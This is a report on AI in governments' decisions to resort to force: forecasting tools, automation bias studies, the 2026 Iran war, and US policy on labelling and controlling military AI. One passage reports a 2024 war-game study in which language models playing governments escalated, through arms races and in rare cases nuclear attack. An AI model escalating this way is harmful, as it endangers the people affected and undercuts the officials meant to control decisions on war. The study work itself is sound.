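# Institutional safeguards for AI in state decisions to use force

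## What does it mean for AI to enter the decision to use force?

Before a state starts or joins a war, people in its government gather information, argue and decide. States have begun to use artificial intelligence in this work. Analysts use it to sift intelligence and forecast an adversary's actions, and armed forces use automation to detect and respond to attacks. Institutional safeguards are changes a state makes to its organisation to limit the risks of using AI this way. It can reserve certain decisions for people, restrict what automated defences may do, have specialists review a machine's output, give an office the duty to object, set up oversight bodies, attach conditions to what it buys, and keep records of how it reached its decision.

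The decision to use force is the decision whether and when to begin armed action against another state or group. How a state fights after that is a separate question with its own body of law. Most public debate about military AI has been about this second question, specifically about autonomous weapons and software that proposes targets.

### The path to a decision for war

Governments usually gather intelligence, draw up options and get legal advice before a leader or cabinet decides whether to go to war. Under many constitutions, the decision then goes to a legislature. The process varies between governments, and leaders sometimes skip steps.

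The work starts with collecting intelligence. Satellites photograph troop movements, agencies intercept calls, officers run human sources and staff read the foreign press. This produces far more material than people can get through, so it makes sense to use machines to process it. Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*, reported that before Linda Weissgold retired as the CIA's deputy director for analysis in 2023, the agency was using algorithms for translation and to alert analysts after hours to developments they should come in to look at.

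Analysts then use the material to assess what the other side is doing, how likely an attack is, and how sure they are. By 2024, thousands of analysts across the eighteen US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a CIA chatbot that wrote annotated summaries of publicly and commercially available data. Forecasting software is also used at this step. Even a plain summary can affect the assessment, because an analyst who reads it instead of the reports cannot see what it left out.

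Next, military staffs and civilian departments work out what the state could do, including doing nothing. The Army War College (2024) described six planners at the US Army's European headquarters who, in the months before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, drafted options for placing forces along NATO's eastern flank. The college is now developing tools to give commands direct access to timely data. Other researchers want AI to be part of the planning itself; *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from Marine Corps University, holds that AI should enhance human planning, not replace it. Weissgold expected war-gaming to be generative AI's "killer app" in intelligence. Whoever or whatever drafts the options has a good deal of influence, because a leader under pressure will rarely choose something that is not on the list.

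Government lawyers then advise whether each option would be lawful. A language model could search precedents for them or draft the opinion. AI's indirect influence is probably more important. A legal opinion on self-defence rests on facts, such as who attacked and whether another attack is coming, and those facts may have come from an AI system that the lawyer cannot examine.

The decision to use force falls to a president, or to a prime minister and cabinet. In Washington, the National Security Council brings together the senior diplomatic, military and intelligence advisers. *How the National Security Council typically functions*, by former council member Treverton, describes its normal job as planning and fully assessing the risks before a president goes to war. A leader could put questions to a chatbot directly, but is more likely to encounter AI output as a line in a briefing. Weissgold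 doubted that a president would ever accept advice on the ground that "the black box just told me so". That is plausible if someone tells the president that the advice came from AI, but less reassuring if the briefing doesn't label it.

Legislatures are the last to enter the decision, and often enter it late. The US Congress holds the power to declare war, and under the War Powers Resolution of 1973 a president must report to it within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. In Britain, a vote in the House of Commons is only a convention. Legislators depend heavily on what the executive tells them. According to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026), officials have been using the Pentagon's generative AI platform to write reports to Congress. Such reports cover many routine subjects, so this is not evidence that AI has shaped the case for a war,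 but the executive uses the same channel to make that case.

### Decision support and automated self-defence

In *Computer says, “war”* (2026), Toni Erskine of the Australian National University and Steven Miller of Harvard distinguish two general ways in which AI could contribute to the resort to force. The first is decision support, in which a system analyses data and offers assessments, predictions or recommendations. It may displace some staff, but a person still makes the final decision. The second is automated self-defence, in which officials authorise a system in advance to detect an attack and respond without any further human decision. Their examples of this are automated responses to cyber attacks, and autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles whose encounters escalate in a way that nobody intended.

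Decision support can be used at every step of the path just described. Automated self-defence goes straight from detection to action, so the options, the legal advice and the leader's consent must come beforehand, when officials set the conditions for a response without knowing what situation will trigger it. A legislature may learn of the decision only from its consequences.

Decision support keeps a human in the loop, so no action follows unless a person initiates or approves it. This makes it look much safer than the other route, but it is unclear how much that person really decides. Witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing on targeting warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Decision support can also develop into automation. Erskine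 and Miller point out that once a support system is part of the network through which commanders give orders, the technical conditions for automating the response are largely in place.

Research on AI in state decisions to use force is recent. One of the few early works was a 2019 article on machine learning and the use of force by the lawyers Ashley Deeks, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray. A project at the Australian National University, funded by the Australian Department of Defence, has since produced two collections of articles. *AI and the Decision to Go to War*, Erskine and Miller's 2024 introduction to the first collection, groups the expected problems into four "complications". First, machines may displace human judgment, causing adversaries to misread each other and a conflict to escalate by accident. Second, individuals may defer to a machine's output with too little checking (automation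 bias) and lose their own skill. Third, algorithmic opacity, the difficulty of explaining how a machine-learning system reached its output, may leave a state unable to justify a war to its citizens or to other states. The fourth is how AI alters the structure and habits of states and armed forces, and how these institutions can change to limit the damage. The remedies that contributors offer for this last complication, such as an AI oversight body to advise decision makers, are proposals. Governments have gone further on nuclear weapons. In 2022, France, Britain and the United States pledged to keep human control of any decision to use them.

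### The rules the decision must meet

*Jus ad bellum* is the set of legal and ethical rules on when a state may use force. Its legal core is in the United Nations Charter of 1945 and is binding. Article 2(4) prohibits states from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence. There are two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs".

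Customary law, the settled practice that binds states because they treat it as law, adds two conditions to self-defence. Force must be necessary, meaning no peaceful course would stop the attack. It must also be proportionate, which lawyers usually take to mean no more force than is needed to halt and repel the attack.

States and scholars have argued for decades about whether a state may use force before it is attacked. A strict reading of Article 51 requires it to wait until an armed attack occurs. Others hold that the word "inherent" preserves an older right to act against an imminent attack. The standard formula for that right comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in the 1840s about a British raid on the steamer *Caroline* that the need to act had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A few governments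 have claimed a broader right to strike at threats that are still forming, but most others have rejected it.

Forecasting software bears directly on this dispute. Suppose a system forecasts an 80 per cent chance of invasion in four months. The warning may be valuable, but it would not justify force under Webster's formula, because four months leave plenty of time for deliberation and other means. A government that wanted to use force on the basis of such a forecast would have to argue that high probability can substitute for imminence. It would then face the question of what the law requires of a state whose forecast turns out wrong.

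The just-war tradition, an ethical tradition several centuries older than the Charter, adds further requirements. War must be a last resort, which overlaps with legal necessity. It must also have a reasonable prospect of success, which the Charter does not require. The tradition's idea of proportionality is broader than the law's, since it weighs the harm of the whole war against the good it would do. Together with the law, these principles form the norms of restraint, which are widely accepted requirements that states refrain from force except in narrow cases.

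Nearly all of these tests require prediction. A government has to estimate what the adversary will do if talks continue, how many people will die, and whether the war can achieve its aim. This makes AI decision support attractive, and it could in principle favour restraint, for instance by showing that a feared attack is not coming. There is rather little evidence on whether existing systems can do this.

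### Two forecasting systems

Raven Sentry is the better described of the two AI systems that come up most in discussions of decisions to use force, and The Decoder's *AI warning system Raven Sentry* explains how it worked. In October 2019, as NATO was withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, a small team of US intelligence officers and Silicon Valley engineers began building a model to predict insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres and the casualties they would cause. The team started from the observation that insurgents often attacked in the same places, and at the same time of year, as fighters had attacked Soviet forces in the 1980s. They trained a neural network on three declassified databases of past attacks and fed it news, social media posts, weather reports and commercial satellite images. Attacks were more likely, for example, when the temperature was above 4°C, the moon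 was less than 30 per cent bright and it was not raining. When several such indicators together crossed a threshold, the system issued a warning for a particular area, which analysts used to decide where to point spy satellites and other classified sources.

According to Colonel Thomas Spahr, who led the experiment, Raven Sentry's model had reached 70 per cent accuracy by October 2020, about the same as human analysts, and worked much faster. The project ended in 2021. Spahr is not an independent source, and a single accuracy figure does not separate missed attacks from false alarms. A more important limitation is that Raven Sentry operated in Afghanistan during a war that had been going on for eighteen years, where insurgent attacks were frequent enough for a model to learn from. Invasions of one state by another are rare, and each comes about in its own way, so success at predicting insurgent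 attacks gives little reason to expect success at predicting invasions.

Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley contractor, says that its AI predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for a US government client four months in advance, with 80 per cent certainty. Bajak reported this claim without independent evidence. Four months before the invasion was late October 2021. Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026) recounts a call in early November in which the director of the CIA, William Burns, told Vladimir Putin that the United States believed Russia was preparing to invade. So even if Rhombus's account is accurate, its AI predicted the invasion at about the same time as the intelligence agencies did. One correct forecast also cannot show that the 80 per cent figure was reliable. Judging that would require the company's other forecasts, including those about wars that did not happen.

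The two examples may also not be independent. A notice titled *The Economist*, from Rhombus's publicist Gradient Consulting, credits Rhombus with building Raven Sentry. The claim deserves some caution because it is promotional, but if it is correct, much of the evidence for machine forecasting of attacks comes from one vendor.

### Generative AI at the Pentagon

Generative AI has spread through the institutions that prepare decisions to use force. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models, in December 2025. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, quoted a senior official who said in September 2026 that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, and that about half a million did so nearly every day. When the second Trump administration took office, about 80,000 people in the department were using any generative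 AI. Another official said the same week that the portal had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The two figures conflict unless they count different things, but both are large.

Most of the uses officials describe are office work. *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT joined the portal in August 2026 for use with controlled unclassified information. But the official whom Harper quoted also said that the department will put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into its special access programmes, which are its most closely held. Intelligence assessments and war plans are kept on networks like those. A planner or analyst who wanted to use GenAI.mil in deciding on a war would therefore need no new system, though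 none of this shows that anyone has done so.

### The 2026 operation against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The war that followed has produced more public evidence of AI in American military operations than any earlier war, and nearly all of it concerns targeting. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Jack Shanahan, a former Pentagon AI chief, said about three months into the war that Maven draws on about 170 sources of information and incorporates Claude, Anthropic's language model. He was speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander in the region, has said that humans make the final decisions to strike.

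On the first day a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Shanahan, who stressed that he had few facts, thought it more likely that people had failed to correct an old entry in a target database. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, another member of the panel, estimated that at a thousand strikes a day, someone making the decisions one after another would have about seventy seconds for each. He doubted that anyone could question the age of the information in that time. His point applies only by analogy to the decision to resort to force, where a leader might have only minutes to judge a warning of attack.

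There is no public evidence that an AI system gave the president or his advisers a forecast, an assessment or a recommendation on the decision to strike. Reporters describe an argument among people. ynet's *How Trump decided to strike Iran*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented his case at the White House on 11 February, and that in the days of debate that followed, senior officials called the prospect of regime change "farcical". Military advisers warned of heavy casualties and regional destabilisation on 18 February, according to the timeline in Gulf News' *How Trump went to war with Iran*. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026), based on extensive anonymous interviews, emphasises the president's instincts and the divisions in his inner circle.

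This does not prove that AI played no part. People who recall a meeting in the Situation Room may not know what software an analyst used three levels down. The timeline also includes CIA intelligence that Iran's leaders would gather at a compound in Tehran. AI might have helped to produce it, as it does with much intelligence work, but no public evidence shows that it did. Feldstein suggests a different connection when he tells O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". If so, AI for targeting could have raised leaders' estimate of their prospects of success before the war began, without anybody consulting an AI on whether to fight. The accounts of the deliberations neither confirm nor rule out this hypothesis.

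Officials warned the president that Iran could close the Strait of Hormuz, attack American forces and survive an attempt at regime change, according to ynet's *Trump was warned an Iran war could spiral* (2026). O'Neill's *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure* (2026) concludes that the failure lay in the president's decision-making, not in the analysis. By then the administration had also cut back the National Security Council, which left fewer experts working on Iran and bypassed structured planning between departments, ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026) reports. Several safeguards that scholars now propose for AI, including expert review and organised dissent, would depend on these same ordinary advisory and planning processes.

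## What goes wrong inside a government that relies on these systems?

A government can misuse AI even when a person makes every final decision. An analyst may accept a wrong forecast, a ministry may stop checking forecasts because they are usually right, and a cabinet may mistake several papers for independent advice when the same model shaped all of them. Researchers have tested the analyst's mistake in experiments, some with soldiers. There is less evidence about ministries and cabinets, and it consists mostly of reasoning, old accidents and experience with targeting software.

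### Do people defer to machines?

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a machine's bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. In a crisis, acting on bad advice could start a needless war, and failing to act could leave a country open to surprise attack. The best-known experiments in military settings have tested only how people respond to bad advice.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a second opinion from an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The opinion was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep their answer or switch.

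After advice from the AI, people with the least background in AI switched their answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, this should worry governments, since many ministers and senior officials probably know a little about AI. But some of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake. The lower rate among those with the most background is also based on few people. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of its knowledge questions correctly.

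*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. In two experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 online, participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight images in about five seconds, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random.

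When the robot disagreed, people reversed their judgement 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. Their accuracy fell after the robot disagreed, from 72 to 54 per cent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 per cent online, which is worse than chance. People who were less sure of their first answer changed it more often. Whether the robot looked human made little difference.

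The set-up made deference fairly reasonable, though. Participants were trying to recall a symbol they had seen for two-thirds of a second, had nothing else to check it against, and never learned whether their earlier answers had been right. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedures, and they recommend repeating it with trained people. An intelligence analyst normally has other reports to consult, but a leader woken at night by a warning of attack may be in much the same position as these participants.

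Studies with military participants have found less deference to AI. For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across all trials, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI.

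Training is a safeguard already in force at West Point, where all cadets learn to work with AI. Kahn and colleagues think this training may explain the result, but they cannot show that it does. People who choose a military academy may already differ from other students, and the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The result for cadets also may not hold for generals.

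Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which Kahn and colleagues treat as a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a trustworthy machine. This figure probably overstates the problem, because the number of trials behind it matches the total number of easier rounds in which the AI gave advice, including those where its advice agreed with the participant's answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected good advice.

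Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system. According to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were strongly averse to the system's recommendations, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, a specialist in the laws of war, describes what appears to be the same research, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but more detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky complains that legal scholars have repeated the claim about automation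 bias so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence.

The complaint is fair, but if the explanations offered as a remedy in this experiment make people more willing to approve a strike, that is an improvement only when the recommendation is sound.

Two smaller pieces of research also suggest that people resist machines on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, one participant wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and nobody who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. These accounts are weak evidence, because people are not always aware of what has influenced them. The Australian Army Research Centre reports on an experiment that recorded what participants did in realistic simulations, and concludes that people may sometimes give a system's output no weight.

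These findings conflict less than they seem to. Holbrook's participants had almost nothing to rely on except the robot. The Israeli soldiers were judging whether a strike was acceptable, and they had their own views on that. People may defer to a machine when they cannot judge for themselves and resist it when they can. A decision on war involves both situations, because a president will have firm views on whether a war is worth fighting but no independent way to tell whether a pattern in satellite images means an invasion. None of these experiments tested ministers or senior commanders on decisions like these.

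Aversion also protects only a leader who knows that the advice came from a machine, which an unlabelled briefing would not reveal.

Kahn and colleagues note that by October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a non-binding political declaration under which they should train people who use or approve military AI, to reduce the risk of automation bias. It is less clear that the declaration covers a minister who only reads the output.

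### When an organisation stops checking

An official who distrusts AI may still have to follow it if the procedure leaves no time for anything else. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing orders could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. This institutional automation bias would be the fault of the leaders who wrote the orders, and it can result from good performance. If a system is right nineteen times out of twenty, a manager has a reason to shorten the review of its output. A shorter review catches fewer errors, which makes the review look even less useful, until eventually someone abolishes it.

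Deference can also accumulate without any change in the rules. Suppose a model estimates an 80 per cent chance of an attack. The analyst reports that an attack is likely, the head of the office writes that the agency expects one, and the minister hears that an attack is coming. Each has deferred only slightly to the level below.

The clearest evidence for the procedural version comes from air defence. In 2003, errors in the tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a combination of human and machine failures, made easier by an established practice of using the automated settings by default. The operators' psychology was only part of the problem, because their organisation had already decided which settings were normal.

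Israel's use of Lavender, a system that identified suspected militants in Gaza, is a more disputed example. Early reports said that officers approved its suggestions within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, individual officers are less to blame, but there is more reason to examine the organisation, because a threshold set by commanders applies to every target.

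Contributors to the Australian National University project on the resort to force see institutional automation bias as one of four organisational changes that AI may bring. Another is disruption to how a government deliberates. An intelligence assessment usually passes through several offices before it reaches a minister, and each office has a chance to object. A dashboard that sends the forecast straight to the minister bypasses those offices. Some people in the industry see this as a benefit, and representatives of the forecasting company Rhombus Power have called on governments to reorganise processes designed around human input. The disruption may be temporary, since governments can reassign responsibilities when existing arrangements fail, but a crisis could occur before they do. AI is not the only cause of such disruption, as the cuts to the National Security Council show.

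AI may also leave steps in a decision that nobody can audit. To examine Britain's decision to go to war in Iraq, Sir John Chilcot's inquiry read the intelligence and questioned the officials who had written and used it. Its 2016 report concluded that war had not been a last resort and that Saddam Hussein had posed no imminent threat. If a machine-learning model had produced the central assessment, the inquiry would have had the model's output and perhaps its data, but might not have been able to establish how the data led to the output. Investigators can ask a current language model to explain its answer, but the explanation may not match the process that produced the answer. Officials also rationalise their decisions, but an inquiry can compare their accounts with colleagues' notes from the time.

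The remaining change is a bias towards the past. Organisations already resist change, and a model trained on historical records can reinforce this by treating the next crisis as a variation on previous ones. Staff may then overlook the threat from an adversary who does something new, mistake a harmless novelty for a threat, or fail to consider a diplomatic offer that has no precedent. The argument applies well to a forecasting model trained on a database of attacks, such as Raven Sentry, but less well to the general-purpose language models of 2026. These can readily draft options that no government has tried, although a hurried staff may not ask for them.

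A government that cannot reconstruct its decisions, or no longer reviews them, becomes less able to learn from them. Britain, for example, responded to the Chilcot inquiry into the Iraq War by revising how its national security departments share information and review strategy. A state that lost this ability to learn might also respond less to criticism from abroad, and so drift from the norms of restraint. This prediction is plausible, but there is no public example of AI having had these effects on a decision to go to war.

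### Groupthink

Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to value agreement so highly that members keep their doubts to themselves. The psychologist Irving Janis developed the idea in the 1970s from studies of American foreign policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. Groupthink is a particular danger in decisions on war because the group is small, works in secret and often depends on the leader's favour. A leader who announces a preference at the start makes it worse.

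AI could add to groupthink by making agreement look better founded than it is. Suppose three agencies each assess whether an adversary is about to attack, and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together in fewer than one case in a hundred (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If all three adopt the same model's answer, they will be wrong together in one case in five, but the minister will see three matching reports in either case.

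Real agencies fall between these extremes. They shared sources and assumptions long before they had AI, as they did when assessing Iraqi weapons in 2002. But a common portal such as GenAI.mil makes it more likely that analysts, planners and the people who review their work will all consult the same models.

A machine's forecast can also make dissent harder. An adviser can attack a colleague's reasoning, but to dispute a figure of 80 per cent, the adviser has to explain what is wrong with it, possibly without knowing where it came from. The effect depends heavily on the leader and on whether the group wants to hear objections. Advice can also fail without groupthink, as in the Iran deliberations, when officials voiced serious doubts and the president went ahead.

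### Errors that nobody can test for in advance

These systems may fail in ways that their users cannot foresee. *Technology and tactics* (Assaad and Williams, 2026) examines this problem through a hypothetical decision-support system. A network of sensors monitors for missile launches, weapons fire and unusual traffic on strategic routes, and a set of models compares the readings with normal peacetime activity. Other models search intelligence, press reports and policy documents for anything unusual. Together they produce a threat analysis, which goes to the decision maker and to a further set of models that recommend ways of using force. This last set draws on data about the adversary's movements that people collected and labelled in peacetime, for civilian purposes.

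Assaad and Williams distinguish three kinds of complexity in such a system. One of these, interactive and nonlinear complexity, comes from the connections between the system's parts, which let a small fault have large effects elsewhere. For example, if the sensors register a routine exercise as a mobilisation, the threat analysis becomes more alarming, and the planning models, which use that analysis unchecked, recommend a stronger response. The warning and the recommendation then appear to the decision maker to confirm each other, although both result from the same error.

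The software complexity that Assaad and Williams describe arises because the models learn from data and work with probabilities. Their response to an unfamiliar situation is hard to predict, and a surprising output could be either an error or a crucial warning. Users who cannot tell the difference may trust the system too much or too little. Assaad and Williams also claim, too sweepingly, that the more intelligent a system is, the less anyone knows about how it produces its outputs. A large model that cites the reports behind its warning may be easier to check than a simple one that gives only a score.

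Dynamic complexity comes from speed and scale. AI develops faster than the rules for using it safely, and people reuse models and data in settings far from the original one. A system may also combine an hour-old satellite image with a day-old intercepted call and an even older press report, which can produce a picture of the adversary that was never true at any single moment. This hardly matters in a slow dispute, but in a crisis the adversary may have ordered its forces to stand down after some of the data was collected.

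Engineers usually find such faults by testing, but the conditions in which a system for decisions on war has to work seldom occur. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, a 2023 article, recalls that the computer scientist David Parnas raised this objection to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for automated missile defence, and resigned from the project's computing panel. He argued that military software normally becomes reliable because people repair it in use, and described programmers travelling by helicopter to fix the software on Navy ships. A nuclear exchange lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs, so the software would have to work on its first real use.

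The article extends the argument to modern AI, arguing that commercial AI succeeds where data is plentiful and rules are stable, and that war offers neither. Its broader scepticism has dated. It joked that war "at machine speed" would always be ten years away, but the pace of American targeting in Iran in 2026 suggests otherwise. The point about data still applies to decisions to start a war, because governments rarely make them, whereas armed forces select targets thousands of times.

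The best-known false alarm also shows what testing can miss. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because it showed only a handful of missiles and he expected a real attack to involve far more. He was using knowledge about the adversary that the system lacked. Assaad and Williams recommend that trained experts review the safety of any decision-support system before a government uses it for decisions on force, and that the review specify which events would require another. Such a review would not guarantee that the next warning is correct, but the person on duty might at least learn from it which situations the system has never encountered.

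### How models behave in simulated crises

Researchers also use war games to study what they cannot test in real life. Assaad and Williams cite a 2020 game about deterrence in which AI-enabled systems were poor at understanding human signals, which made escalation more likely. A state often signals by holding back, for example by stopping its ships short of a boundary. A machine that mistakes this for hesitation, or does not register it, may continue when a person would have paused.

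In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five early language models play the governments of eight invented countries, choosing from actions that ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated to some degree, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a base version of GPT-4, which its developer had not yet trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

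This experiment is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old, and their successors can't safely be assumed to be either more or less aggressive. The method also has limits that would apply to newer models. The researchers choose the scenario and the menu of actions, and a menu with many violent options makes violent choices more likely. The models bear no consequences and may respond as though they were writing fiction or playing a board game. Judging whether a model is too aggressive also requires knowing what experienced people would do in the same game.

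Most importantly, these models played heads of government. In a decision-support system, a model would draft an assessment or a list of options for people who might reject it. A game that tested this would give the same crisis to groups of officials with and without AI, and compare their decisions. It would also need to vary the quality of the AI's advice, since relying on that advice may improve officials' decisions when it is good as well as harm them when it is bad.

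### The case for AI in crisis decisions

Governments have started disastrous wars without AI, so these systems should be compared with real leaders and officials, who get tired, have prejudices and work with limited time. Several researchers argue that AI could help them do better.

One argument for using AI in military planning is that it could help commanders consider more options. Interviews with 30 current and former NATO commanders and staff officers found that they rely heavily on professional judgement and intuition when they plan. Experienced people often judge well this way, but they can also settle too early on a familiar answer. The US Army's 2023 planning handbook allows a commander who is very short of time to have the staff develop a single course of action. Software that can quickly work through terrain, weather, forces and likely civilian harm could keep more alternatives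 under consideration while leaving the choice to the commander. It could also draw diagrams or run simulations that expose a weakness in the commander's understanding of the situation.

This could help a cabinet too, particularly if the alternatives include diplomacy or waiting. But if the system ranks the options, a tired group may discuss only the one at the top. And if it contains only military options, it will make a government better at planning the use of force without helping it decide whether to use any.

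Shereshevsky describes a related danger in targeting. People working without AI might identify a hundred lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce fifty a day. Armed forces have often held back only because they lacked the capacity to strike everything the law allowed, and AI removes that limit. Something similar could happen before a war. A government that discovers many more threats, and has a workable plan for each, will more often see force as both justified and feasible. Shereshevsky acknowledges that his argument about targeting is theoretical, and extending it to the start of wars is more speculative still.

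Fatigue can also impair decisions. On the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, reporters described the president's advisers as puffy-eyed from lack of sleep. The Army's handbook warns that tired commanders leave out important guidance. AI could take over some of the reading and drafting, and wearable devices could warn people when their sleep or heart rate suggests they should rest. Leaders may not welcome these devices, because the data would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service and a rival could use it to question a minister's fitness. A rota that lets people sleep would provide much of the same benefit.

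The political scientists Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler make the more ambitious argument that AI could reduce misperception between adversaries. Leaders tend to see their own military preparations as defensive and the other side's as threatening. A system might help them recognise the adversary's fears, for example by describing how a planned exercise would look to the other side. Current language models can easily attempt this, but it is hard to know whether the result is accurate. A model can draw on an adversary's speeches and newspapers, but the fear that matters in a crisis may be one the adversary has carefully hidden. A convincing but wrong account of that fear could be worse than an admission of ignorance.

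Nobody has yet shown either these benefits or the harms in a real decision on war. A tool can improve a decision without being fit to make it, though critics who say that AI cannot exercise judgement sometimes treat that as settling whether it can help. Assaad and Williams are more careful. They hold that people should always decide on the use of force, but they do not base this on any technical inability of AI.

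Distrust of machines can also cause harm. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. A safeguard that only taught people to doubt the machine would not have helped them.

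## Do national rules on military AI reach the decision to go to war?

Defence ministries have been writing rules for AI for several years, mostly for weapons. Scholars who study the decision to use force complain that these rules offer little at the political level, where presidents and ministers decide. Three questions help test this complaint: is a rule binding, does it cover software that gives advice or only weapons, and does it affect what ministers and heads of government may do, or at least what they read? The United States has published more such rules than any other country, but in 2026 it repealed some of the most relevant ones.

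### The American framework of 2024 and its repeal

In October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to manage its risks. A companion framework listed prohibited uses. Most of the prohibitions protected individuals, for example from being tracked solely for exercising their constitutional rights. One required agencies to keep a human in the loop for presidential decisions on nuclear weapons. Another barred them from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers that it was.

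This last rule directly addressed the unlabelled briefing, but the word "solely" made it narrow. An analyst who rewrote the opening of a model's assessment could argue that the ban no longer applied, and most AI-assisted analysis probably involves a person at some stage.

The framework also defined "high-impact" uses, in which AI output is a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks, including to national security or international norms. A forecast used to justify a pre-emptive strike seems to fit this definition. Agencies had to assess the risks of such uses, test the systems and train staff against automation bias, although an agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements. So for about nineteen months the United States had rules that bound its agencies, covered decision support and affected what a president read, but they did not restrict the president,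 who could still ignore a warning label.

President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework was the main guidance associated with the 2024 memorandum, so its prohibitions appear to have been rescinded too. Some of the banned uses, such as the unlawful suppression of speech, remain illegal. The duty to label machine-made analysis was a policy choice, and the new memorandum contains no equivalent.

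The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Officials had 120 days to draw up standard testing methods and a training curriculum on the capabilities and limitations of current AI. These duties apply to AI in general, so they cover forecasting models as well as drones.

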